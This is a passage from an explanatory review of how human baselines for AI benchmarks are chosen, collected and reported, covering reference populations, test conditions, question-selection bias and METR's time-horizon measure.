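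In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked more detailed questions about a narrower group of benchmarks. They examined the papers behind 101 benchmarks for visual question answering, in which the test-taker answers questions about images. These were all those in a popular testing toolkit as of January 2026. An AI model found the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry against the original paper.

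Of the 101 benchmarks, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a human score. Of those 47, 19 also reported how many people produced the score, and 28 did not. One paper gave a time limit and one gave the screen resolution.

These omissions make the scores hard to interpret. A human score of 90% might come from two of the benchmark's own developers or from a hundred strangers. In an experiment by the same team, changing the viewing conditions shifted human accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on a single benchmark. Kang and colleagues note that poor documentation doesn't prove the original studies were careless, since the researchers may have controlled everything properly without writing it down.

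The reasons for collecting human scores may explain why the descriptions are so brief. Of the 47 scores, 40 were above 70%, and papers often used them to motivate the benchmark by showing that people could do the tasks. A rough score from a few colleagues is enough for that, but not for claiming that a model has overtaken people. Once the score is in a table, however, later readers can use it for either purpose.

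About half of the image benchmarks have a human baseline, compared with a third of the benchmarks in the conference papers. The two samples differ in subject, period and selection, so they can't show whether human baselines are becoming more or less common. Both reviews suggest that a reader who wants to compare a model with people will often find no human score. When there is one, the image benchmarks suggest that it will usually be described in too little detail for a close comparison.

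### Fields that would make a human result reusable

Adding fields to a reporting form doesn't get people to fill them in. On the Evaluation Cards website, the median benchmark has 10.7% of its documentation complete. Batzner and colleagues kept the number of required fields small so that contributors could still add older, incomplete results. They accepted a new field if somebody already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others could supply it in future.

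The human field should pass all three tests. The 545 runs under "Human" show that people already report this information. The score is easy to misread without it, and evaluators know whether they tested a person. It makes sense to require this field and leave the rest optional. Later versions of the schema can add fields without rewriting old records, and until then contributors could agree on common labels within `additional_details`.

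A reusable human result would have these fields:

- The type of evaluatee: a human, an AI system or the two working together. At present, human results sit among the models, and only their names give them away.
- The number of people, and how many of them answered each item. More than half of the image benchmarks with a human score don't say how many people took part.
- Their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. The label "Human" can mean anyone from a crowdworker to a virologist.
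- The exact items and answer format. Without these, it is easy to compare experts who took a harder version with a model that took an easier one, as happened with the Virology Capabilities Test.
- The time limit, the time people actually took and the tools they could use, including AI. Only one of the 101 image benchmarks gives a time limit. For questions about images, the size and resolution of the display belong here too.
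- Pay and other incentives. Neither Every Eval Ever nor Evaluation Cards has a dedicated field for them, and a low score may just reflect a lack of effort.
- The uncertainty of the score and the way evaluators combined individual results. In *Measuring what Matters*, only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A majority vote can also be much more accurate than the average person who took part in it.
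- The original source and date of the human score. Developers and leaderboards often copy scores from elsewhere, and readers need to be able to find the study that produced them.
- The reason for any blank: unknown, withheld or not applicable. A missing time limit is a gap in a person's record, but a missing temperature isn't.

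## Which people should be tested, and how is a human baseline collected?

Evaluators can't answer their question with a human baseline if they tested the wrong people, even if they document it well. The reference population is the group the baseline should represent, such as average adults, trained professionals or top experts. Some evaluators instead use the best person on each item, who may differ from item to item.

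In the invented example below, five people and a model each complete five accounting tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained adult A | 40 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Untrained adult B | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Professional C | 70 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Professional D | 90 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
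| Top expert E | 80 | 95 | 85 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Best person on each task | 90 | 95 | 85 | 80 | 90 | 88 |
| Model | 85 | 70 | 80 | 65 | 75 | 75 |

The model's average of 75 is 40 points above the untrained adults' average and 10 above the professionals', but 5 below the top expert and 13 below the best person on each task. Depending on the comparison, it would be true to report that the model beats people or that it loses to them. Averaging all five people gives 56, but that number mostly reflects how many people of each kind took part.

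The score of 88 combines the best work of C, D and E, and nobody in the table reached it alone. It is what a team would score if it always gave each task to the member who would do it best. It also tends to rise as more people are tested, because a sixth person could raise the best score on a task but could not lower it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle environments whose rules the player has to discover. Its scoring compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level was originally the second-best person's result. That result could depend partly on luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the shortest solution out of reach. The ARC Prize Foundation now uses the median player's result on each level.

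ARC Prize also describes the environments as 100% solvable by humans because at least two people beat each one, but that doesn't mean a typical person can. In the 25 environments with published attempts, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In two of those environments, only two people succeeded, out of 12 who tried one and 14 who tried the other.

### The case for ordinary adults

To measure how close AI systems are to matching the whole range of human thinking, Burnell and colleagues propose testing them on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. For the human baseline, they would give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school diploma).

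The main argument for this sample is that a claim about general intelligence is a claim about people in general, and testing a few graduate students or the researchers' colleagues can't show how widely human abilities vary. The researchers add the education requirement because they also care about real-world situations, which call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults, and often through formal schooling.

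A broad sample also lets evaluators report more than an average. Burnell and colleagues would calculate the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each. One that outperformed 99% of people on nine faculties but only 20% on social cognition would have a weakness that an overall average could hide. They chose the 99th percentile as their highest standard partly because it is hard to estimate the uncertainty around the single best score.

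People and AI systems should have equal access to tools. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures what it remembers, so people should be able to search too. The researchers also want private tasks, because systems may have seen the answers to public ones in training, and an independent check of the results.

The proposal doesn't say which country's demographics the sample should match, or whether it should represent the world. Its education requirement excludes many adults and probably makes the human scores higher than those of adults as a whole. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a representative sample would miss some of the human range, so a system at the 99th percentile in every area would need further study. They also say that these tests can't replace trying a system on the work it will do.

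### When experts are the better comparison

A company that wants a model to do its accounts would otherwise hire an accountant, so it needs to know how the model compares with accountants. Most adults have never closed a company's books, so nearly all of a representative sample might score close to zero on a test of that skill. A model that scored 10% could then outperform 95% of them and still be useless for the job.

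Dangerous skills call for experts for a similar reason. Few people can work out why a virology experiment failed, and that scarcity is itself a form of protection. A model could do better than the average adult while knowing no more than a biology student, so only specialists' scores can show when it has become worrying. (Whether a model helps amateurs is a separate question, which requires testing amateurs with and without it.)

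Experts have drawbacks as a reference population. They are expensive and hard to recruit, and "expert" can mean someone with a license, long experience or outstanding ability. Their knowledge is also narrow. A specialist in influenza may know little more than a beginner about plant viruses, so the average score of a panel with mixed specialties can understate what the right specialist would score.

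DeepMind's proposal suits its purpose, but it shouldn't become the default for every benchmark. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends choosing novices, experts or both, depending on the comparison researchers want to make. Testing both is often worth the cost. On LabOPBench, the best model came between undergraduates and PhD participants, so testing only one group would have missed that the model outperformed one and trailed the other.

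### Tying difficulty to the world's population

Another option is to estimate how well a wider population would do instead of testing it. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use a five-stage method to try to build scales on which a question's difficulty reflects the share of the world's population who could answer it.

1. Collect questions that people have already answered. The team took text-only questions from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a free set of reasoning tests called ICAR, and the health study UK Biobank. It noted what share of people got each one right.
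2. Rate what each question demands. A language model applies the rubrics of ADeLe, an existing framework with 18 scales for abilities and areas of knowledge. Each question gets a level on every scale, from 0 to 5 or higher.
3. Estimate how the world would do. Researchers give a language model the question, the share of test-takers who got it right and a description of those people. They then ask what share of the world's population would succeed under similar exam conditions. The model has to allow for differences in age, schooling and health, and for what people forget after leaving school.
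4. Convert that share, *p*, into a difficulty level, *L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), where *B* is the base of the scale.
5. Check the estimates against groups whose results are already known.

One PISA question asks for a man's walking speed, given the length of his steps. Of the 15-year-olds who took the test, 19% got it right. Suppose the language model estimates that 8% of the world's population would. With a base of 10, the question's level is −log₁₀(0.08), or about 1.1. A question that 1% of people could answer would be at level 2, and one that 0.1% could answer would be at level 3.

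ADeLe originally assumed a base of about 10 for every scale. To test this, Romero and colleagues took the questions for which a given ability was the highest demand, or tied for highest. They averaged the estimated difficulty at each rubric level and fitted a straight line through the averages. If the line has slope *m*, the base is 10<sup>*m*</sup>, so a slope of 1 would confirm the original assumption.

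The slopes varied a lot between scales, giving a base of about 5 for knowledge, 32 for volume (how long a task takes a competent person) and 1.6 for comprehension. Going up three levels therefore cuts the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 130 for knowledge, 33,000 for volume and only 4 for comprehension. Without a correction, "level 4" would mean very different things on different scales. Some of the fits are weak. The line for social cognition sloped the wrong way, probably because there were too few difficult questions.

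This method is attractive because evaluators could place a model on a human scale even when nobody has taken the benchmark, and could place particular groups, such as PISA students, on the same scale. Romero and colleagues compare their reference population to the definition of the meter, where the exact choice matters less than everyone using the same one. That is a fair defense of the unit, but it doesn't make the world's population the right standard for "human level". This population includes babies and people with dementia, and the team acknowledges that AI may match this population more easily than it would match healthy, educated people.

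The method depends heavily on the third stage. To check it, the researchers gave language models the success rates of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to predict the rates for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the five language models were off by 3 to 4.3 percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup gave an average error of 6.8 points, so the models' adjustments helped.

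On TIMSS, the language models were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. Their predictions also correlated less strongly with the true rates, at 0.53 to 0.71 compared with 0.83. The researchers averaged the two sets of figures differently, so this comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think the adjustments helped. The correlation also varied by country: it was about 0.59 in a group that included the US, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

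Even the good ICAR result covers only people who took the test. In the main ICAR sample, the average age was 26, most participants were students and about three-quarters lived in the US. Extrapolating to the world assumes that a language model can accurately predict how everyone else would have scored, and nobody has checked this by testing a representative sample of the world.

The estimates also vary by language model. On TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world's population differed from the students' actual results by an average of 9 points, while the other four models' estimates differed by an average of 43 to 45 points. For now, the method is a promising way to compare the difficulty of questions, but it can't replace testing people.

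### Collecting the scores

Cowley and colleagues base their framework on three principles: allowing for differences between human and machine thinking, matching the items as closely as possible, and following good practice from psychology. They demonstrated the framework with a study in which 134 people and an image classifier learned to recognize unfamiliar objects from one or five examples.

Cowley and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. This is quick, but researchers can't see whether participants are concentrating. ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in person in San Francisco, which gave it more control but limited the study to people who could get there. Members of the research team shouldn't be baseline participants, because they know too much about how the task should work. Cowley and colleagues turned away anyone who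 had done their laboratory's earlier tasks.

On a crowdwork site, researchers can screen participants by requiring a minimum number of completed tasks and a good record. They can also set equipment requirements, since a blurry image is harder to judge on a small screen. For professionals, it makes sense to check licenses and experience. Every filter changes the reference population. People with hundreds of approved online tasks are probably more careful than average and more used to tests, so they are a poor sample of adults in general.

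A pilot, or small trial run, shows whether people understand the instructions, how long the task takes and whether the software works. Cowley and colleagues also used their pilot to set pay. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so they used the pilot participants' speed to set a payment per task that came to roughly $15 an hour.

**Pay and bonuses.** Researchers owe participants fair pay, but they also need them to try hard. ARC Prize paid about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment solved. Solving four would add $20, a modest incentive on top of a generous base. A badly designed pay scheme can reward giving up, as in the time-horizon study.

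**Instructions and practice.** How much instruction and practice people should get depends on what the test is meant to measure. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning, so practice would have invalidated the results. ARC Prize told both people and AI systems which actions were available but not how to play, and gave each person one attempt per environment. On a coding benchmark with an unfamiliar editor, a practice task would keep the baseline from measuring how quickly people learn the editor.

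Cowley and colleagues wanted to measure learning from examples without letting memory or earlier knowledge interfere. They used computer-generated objects that nobody had seen before and labeled them with letters instead of names. During the test, they showed people blurred reminders of the earlier examples, because the classifier had its examples stored.

A time limit can change what a test measures. UK Biobank participants had two minutes for 13 reasoning questions, so their scores partly reflect speed. People's answers can also get worse as they tire, while a model's needn't get worse over a long test. Researchers can keep sessions short and give each person the questions in a different random order, so that the same ones don't always come last.

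**Attention checks** are items that anyone paying attention should get right. In Cowley and colleagues' study, 10% of the trials were attention checks or had an obvious answer. The rest were split evenly between easy and hard, so that people wouldn't get bored or discouraged.

Removing careless participants can raise the human score. Suppose 90 people average 80% on a four-choice test and another 10 guess at random and average 25%. Excluding the guessers raises the overall average from 74.5% to 80%. This is reasonable if the question is what people can do when they try. But researchers should choose the exclusion rule before they see the scores, base it on attention checks, and report how many people it removed. Otherwise, they could keep excluding low scorers until people beat the model.

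Graders shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote an answer. It also helps to report results by type of item. In Cowley and colleagues' study, people got 70% of hard trials right after seeing one example of the object, while the classifier got 37%. With five examples, the classifier got 80% and people got 72%. The researchers collected 50 people's answers to each trial, so they could also report how much people varied. They asked participants how demanding the task was, which helped rule out that people did well only because the task was too easy.

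### Two baselines from October 2026

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, developed by Scale AI and Elorian, of 522 questions about things that images and videos imply but don't show, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Twenty human annotators scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models in the paper, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs has since listed Gemini 4 Argon in first place with 55.4%.

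A professional data-annotation provider supplied the annotators. The paper doesn't give their ages, education or countries, or report whether any of them had also written or reviewed the questions. Each question apparently got one answer, with each annotator answering about 26, because the 459 answers they were sure about and the 63 they were unsure about add up to 522, the number of questions. The paper gives a margin of error for every model but not for the human score, but a gap of nearly 40 points is too large to be due to chance in who answered which question.

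The way the team chose the questions is a bigger reason for caution. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and only 15% passed all three rounds of review. Reviewers dropped tasks if the answer was plainly visible or if people didn't agree on it. Keeping only questions with agreed answers will produce a high human score. Guo and colleagues also note that agreement within a demographically narrow group doesn't show that everyone would interpret a scene the same way.

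This selection doesn't undermine the main finding. The review rules didn't favor questions that models get wrong, so the benchmark shows that many visual questions are easy for people but not for leading models. It doesn't show that people get 93% of such inferences right in everyday life, where scenes are often ambiguous.

The other baseline gave almost the opposite result. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reported that 12 accountants averaged about 37% on four tasks, each of which involved searching a company's files for the right numbers and preparing a table for the month-end accounts. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than 10 minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

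Barton works for Mercor, which sells expert labor to AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Mercor also used accountants from its own marketplace to create APEX-Accounting, the benchmark the study is based on. It therefore benefits when its benchmarks attract attention, although it has no obvious reason to want accountants to do badly. The benchmark is closed (Mercor, 2026), so outsiders can't easily judge whether the tasks are fair.

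Barton calls the participants junior accountants, but all of them were licensed, and they averaged about five and a half years of experience. The label matters because the people who wrote the tasks expected juniors to average 30% and mid-level accountants 55%. A score of 37% is slightly better than expected for juniors but would be poor for mid-level accountants.

Barton acknowledges other reasons for the low scores. The tasks were first written to stump AI models, and the writers added realistic requirements that were easy to miss. These requirements built on each other, so overlooking one number could ruin the whole answer. Unlike real employees, participants had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the company. The tasks also left out work with clients, and Barton doesn't claim that accountants are replaceable.

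The accountants also did simplified versions of the benchmark's tasks, so their 37% shouldn't be compared with the best model's score on the full benchmark. *APEX-Accounting (2026)* reports that the best model met 56.4% of the scoring criteria there, and that 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model. Barton explains that some benchmark tasks now take several experts tens of hours to build, and that one person couldn't finish them without similar time and help.

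The two studies tested different people, but their results probably depend at least as much on the choice of tasks. Guo and colleagues kept questions on which people agreed, while the Mercor study used questions full of details that are easy to overlook. A fairer test of accountants against models would start with a random sample of real month-end work, chosen before anyone knew whether the accountants or the models would find it hard.

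## How much do test conditions change who comes out ahead?

The same people can score much better or worse on the same questions depending on how they take the test. Kang and colleagues measured this effect for questions about images. They drew 96 questions at random from each of ten benchmarks, 960 in all, and gave them to 153 people and 20 models. The people gave 35,136 answers. One hundred people took the main test online, 20 took it in a laboratory, and 33 took a later version with more answer options.

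The source benchmarks offer between two and five options per question. For the main test, the researchers kept the correct option and one random wrong one, so that guessing would score 50% on every benchmark. They varied how long the image stayed on screen (80 milliseconds or as long as the person wanted) and whether the question appeared before the image or only after it. Eighty milliseconds is enough to get the gist of a scene but generally too short for people to move their eyes.

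| Condition | Image on screen | Question first appears | Human accuracy (online) | Models scoring higher, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% | 13 |
| Free viewing | As long as wanted | After the image | 75.8% | 7 |
| Guided search | As long as wanted | Before the image | 81.0% | 6 |

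Seven models beat people who saw the image only briefly but lost to people who had seen the question first and could take their time. Seeing the question first added 5.2 points when people worked at their own pace, but only 1.8 points when they saw the image briefly. The physical size of the image mattered less, with accuracy rising by only 2.7 points as the width increased from 2.5 to 6.7 inches.

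A 14-point swing between test conditions changes who comes out ahead only when people and models have similar scores. The seven models that were ahead of people in some conditions and behind in others all scored between 68% and 76%, and most are small or a few years old. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5% and GPT-6 Luna 88.4%, so both were ahead of people in every condition, although neither is its developer's strongest model.

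### Answer options and image detail

Changing the answer format can also reverse a result. Kang and colleagues gave 192 of the questions to a new group with the original options restored, an average of about four per question. In guided search, the new group scored 57.8%, while the earlier group scored 73.6% on the same questions with two options.

Most of that drop is probably because random guesses are right less often when there are more options. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share they know is (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). That gives 47% with two options and 44% with about four, so people seem to have known nearly as much in both versions.

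Having more options lowered some models' scores more than others'. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 73.8% with two options, level with people, and 72.7% with the original options, 15 points ahead of them. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 81.7%, 8 points ahead of people, to 51.3%, 6.5 points behind. Comparing people's scores on two options with a model's score on four would give a third, meaningless result.

The biggest puzzle in the experiment is the low human score on V*, a benchmark about details in high-resolution images. The published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% in guided search and about 48% in the two glimpse conditions, which is no better than guessing. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the published one covers the whole benchmark in its original format, but the experiment cut the answer options to two, which should have made the questions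 easier.

A likely explanation is that people couldn't see the answers. The images were at most 6.7 inches wide, and participants couldn't zoom in. They may also not have looked very hard, since the median look lasted about two seconds when people set their own pace. Kang and colleagues say that a version with zoom would test the first explanation. Other published scores were closer to the ones Kang and colleagues found. On Winoground, which tests whether people can match each image to its caption when the captions are similar, the published score of 89.5% is within two points of their guided-search result.

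A model's score also depends on how much of an image it receives. Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.5% with a limit of 1,280 visual tokens (the pieces in which a model reads an image), 83.4% with 256, 80.9% with 64 and 76.1% with 16. People scored 81.0% in guided search, so whether the model beat them depended on a setting that leaderboard readers rarely see.

### Do people and models miss the same questions?

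A model and a group of people can get the same score while missing different questions. To compare their mistakes, Kang and colleagues counted the questions on which a model was right and most people were wrong, or the reverse. They divided that count by the number expected if the model's mistakes fell at random. A ratio of 1 means the mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance, and a lower ratio means the model and the people tend to miss the same questions.

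SigLIP, an older model, converts the image and the text into numbers separately and then checks how well they match. If its mistakes were random, it would disagree with the glimpse group, who barely saw the image, on about 430 of the 960 questions. It actually disagreed on about 370, a ratio of 0.87. This was its lowest ratio across the four conditions, so its mistakes were most like those of the glimpse group.

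All six SigLIP models came closest to one of the two glimpse conditions, while eight of the 14 models that read the image and question together came closest to guided search. The six models' low accuracy mostly explains their resemblance to glimpse viewers, though SigLIP also processes an image without knowing the question, as those viewers did. The count of eight could be anywhere from four to eleven, depending on how the researchers handled ties and measured agreement. They don't claim that the models see as people do.

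Results on individual questions are more informative here. Every model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people missed in guided search, and for the stronger models these came mainly from three benchmarks with fine detail or realistic scenes. So 81.0% is not a ceiling on what people can do. At least 85% of guided-search participants correctly answered each of 518 questions, and only two of those questions were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models that read the image and question together. Questions that nearly everyone can answer but nearly no good model can are very rare in a random sample from these benchmarks.

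### Identical conditions or the best workable ones?

As V* shows, a person and a model can receive the same image file while the detail that matters reaches only one of them. This is a difficulty with giving both sides identical conditions, which seems fair and is roughly what Burnell and colleagues recommend. The alternative is to give each side the best workable conditions, such as a zoom function for people and full resolution for models.

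The case for the second approach draws on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*). A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but this may just be poor motor control. When psychologists show babies puppet shows instead, the babies stare longer at objects that float without support.

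A gap in performance can remain even under better test conditions. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because he fell short even when he didn't have to speak, the difference in language ability between chimpanzees and humans is more likely to be real.

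Firestone draws three guidelines from such cases: put human-like limits on machines, put machine-like limits on people, and adapt the task to each. The 80-millisecond glimpse applies the second. Firestone was writing about image classifiers, but the same issues arise with language models.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers readily take a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, but are slow to take success as proof that it has one. With people, researchers reason in both directions. One of their examples is a study by Hu and Frank (2024) that tested whether models can distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. The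 question also required the model to judge grammar explicitly, which wasn't part of the ability under study.

A model can also fail because it doesn't get enough computation. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In one question, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars needs larger jars because something was too big. The model favored "jars" as the thing that was too big when it ran few repetitions, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when it ran more.

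With this approach, it is hard to decide what counts as an obstacle and what is part of the ability. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, such as working out what happens to MNO if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models couldn't do reliably without tools.

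Both sides have a point. Counting isn't analogy, but people had to keep track of positions too, and a model that needs a tool to solve the puzzles can't solve them unaided. If critics can blame every failure on some side issue, no result will ever count against a model. Settling the dispute takes an experiment that removes the suspected obstacle, as the sign-language project did. If a model solves the shuffled puzzles once it can run code, it probably had trouble with counting. If it still fails, trouble with counting doesn't explain the failure.

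Human scores also measure performance under particular test conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving the visual puzzles of an earlier version of ARC, says its average shows "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do". Better pay for correct answers, a tighter time limit or a broader sample might change that average. The study distinguishes this performance from competence, meaning whether any person could solve the puzzle in principle. ARC Prize's rule that at least two people must have beaten each environment is closer to a measure of competence.

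The right test conditions depend on the claim. Anyone claiming that models or people can't do a task should give them every reasonable chance to do it. A company deciding who should do its accounts should let the accountant and the model each work as they would on the job, with their usual software and time. Identical conditions are best for finding out what causes a difference, since anything that varies could be the cause. Where the budget allows, testing people under more than one set of conditions is better still. The evidence that a model outperforms people is much stronger for the six models that beat them even in guided search than for the seven that beat them only when people were rushed or saw the question too late.

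### Conditions to match or report

The table covers the conditions most likely to change a result.

| Condition | How it can tilt the comparison | Reasonable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | One side may misunderstand the task or the required form of the answer | Pilot the wording on people and models, and publish both versions |
| Worked examples | One side may have seen far more examples, as the models had on GLUE | Give both the same examples, or report how many each had |
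| Tools | A calculator or the ability to run code prevents many slips | Allow the same kinds of tools, or none |
| Internet access | A test-taker may find the answers to a public benchmark | Allow it for both or neither, and keep some items private |
| Time | People and models both tend to do better with longer to work | Report people's time limit and time taken, and the model's effort setting and token limit |
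| Attempts | The best of six attempts is usually better than one | Compare the average single attempt on each side |
| Answer format | More options leave less room for lucky guesses | Use the same options and scoring |
| Screen and input resolution | Small details may reach only one side | Let people zoom, and report what each side received |

The wording of instructions can lower a model's score in ways that have no human equivalent. Kang and colleagues tried five wordings of the request to answer with a single letter. Three of the models replied in full sentences to two of the wordings, and the GPT models did so for one. The researchers left those wordings out for the models concerned. Otherwise, the scoring would have marked the replies wrong even when the model had picked the right option.

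The closest thing to a time limit for a model is often its effort setting, which controls how much text it generates before answering. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simple questions, tested models at several settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 79.3% of single attempts right at low effort and 91.7% at maximum effort, while some other models hardly changed. A report that gives only the model's name therefore omits a setting that can change the score by about 12 points.

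For questions about images, Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard human test. Of their four conditions, it is the closest to how people usually test models, and it produced the most agreement among participants. Kang and colleagues also recommend using the same items, options and scoring for people and models. Where a benchmark depends on fine detail, people should be able to zoom or view the image at full resolution, or the human score should be labelled "display-limited". Reports should give the viewing time, question order, image size and resolution, viewing distance, answer format, number of people per item and how much they agreed.

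These are sensible rules, and cheap to follow when the evaluators are collecting new data.

### Questions chosen because models got them wrong

Matching the test conditions for people and models can't correct for a biased choice of questions. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 1,000 equally hard questions correctly. A benchmark's developers run the model four times on each question and keep the questions it gets wrong at least once. They will keep about 185, and the model's recorded score on those will be only 73%. If they ran the model on those questions again, it would score about 95%, because its earlier mistakes were due to chance.

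In practice, some questions really are harder for models and stay hard on a fresh run. Selecting questions that a model fails then shows its weak spots accurately but gives a misleading picture of its general ability. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, shows how strong this effect can be. Its developers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests.

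*Humanity's First Exam* applies the same idea to easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what color the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions in 23 categories and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd.

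This left 315 starting questions, called seeds. Each had four variants with small changes, such as different names or a different layout, and every variant also had to draw a wrong answer from at least one model.

The researchers tested people only on the seed questions. Four people answered each one, and nobody answered a question they had written or reviewed. They could use pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but not a calculator, web search, AI or copy and paste. Of their 1,260 answers, 80.3% were correct, which is surprisingly low for questions that everyone is supposed to find easy.

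Kelly and colleagues then dropped the 64 seeds that fewer than three of the four people had solved, along with their variants. An audit for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and similar faults removed another 115. The final benchmark has 136 seeds and three variants of each, for a total of 544 questions. People scored 90.8% on the 136 seeds.

Nobody tested people on 408 of the 544 questions. Kelly and colleagues point out that models found the seeds and variants about equally hard. But that is weak evidence that people would too, because in their own results people and models struggled with different things. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved.

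The 90.8% is also probably somewhat higher than a new group of people would score, because the researchers calculated it from the same answers they used to choose the seeds. If every seed had the same 80% chance of a correct answer, keeping only those that at least three of four people solved would raise the average to 87.5% without making any question easier.

The choice of questions favored people in two ways, by requiring models to fail and people to succeed. Even so, the 18 models in the main results averaged about 90% on the same seeds, about the same as the people. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right on the full benchmark. Sixteen of the 18 were released after the researchers finished collecting questions, so bad luck during selection can't have lowered those models' scores.

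Kelly and colleagues don't present this as a win for models, and they directly compare only which categories are hard for people and for models. Still, these numbers don't seem to show that people beat the best models at simple questions. The result might change if people could use a calculator or had a reason to check their work, since many of their mistakes look like slips. For example, three out of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

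*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The risk is greatest with easy questions, because it seems pointless to test people on them. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, people got one answer in five wrong on the original seeds, so assuming a perfect human score would have overstated their performance.

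The mix of categories also matters, since adding image questions would help people and adding arithmetic would help models. People were most accurate on questions about what is in an image (84% on the original seeds) and least accurate on math and following symbolic rules (76%). Models were most accurate on math and rules (98% on the final seeds) and least accurate on images (83%).

The benchmark's main measure is the chance that a model answers a seed and its three variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. There is no human score to compare, because nobody has asked the same people to answer all 16 times. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 80.5% although it gets 95.6% of single attempts right. A person with a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right 21% of the time if their mistakes were independent. People's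 mistakes are surely not independent, since somebody who understands a question will often keep getting it right, so the true figure could be much higher.

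## How are human completion times used to measure models?

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, gives people and models the same tasks but does not compare their scores. It times people to measure how long each task is, and runs models to measure how often they succeed. It combines these results into a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues proposed the measure because models quickly reach near-maximum scores on individual benchmarks, and scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Human working time gave them a common scale for GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 110 minutes.

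### From human times to a horizon

The calculation has four steps.

1. Time several skilled people on each task.
2. Take the geometric mean of the successful times. This is the task's length, *t*.
3. Run the model on each task about eight times and score every run as a pass or a fail.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

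The curve is a logistic function:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's passes and fails. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the model's odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from 5 hours to 10.

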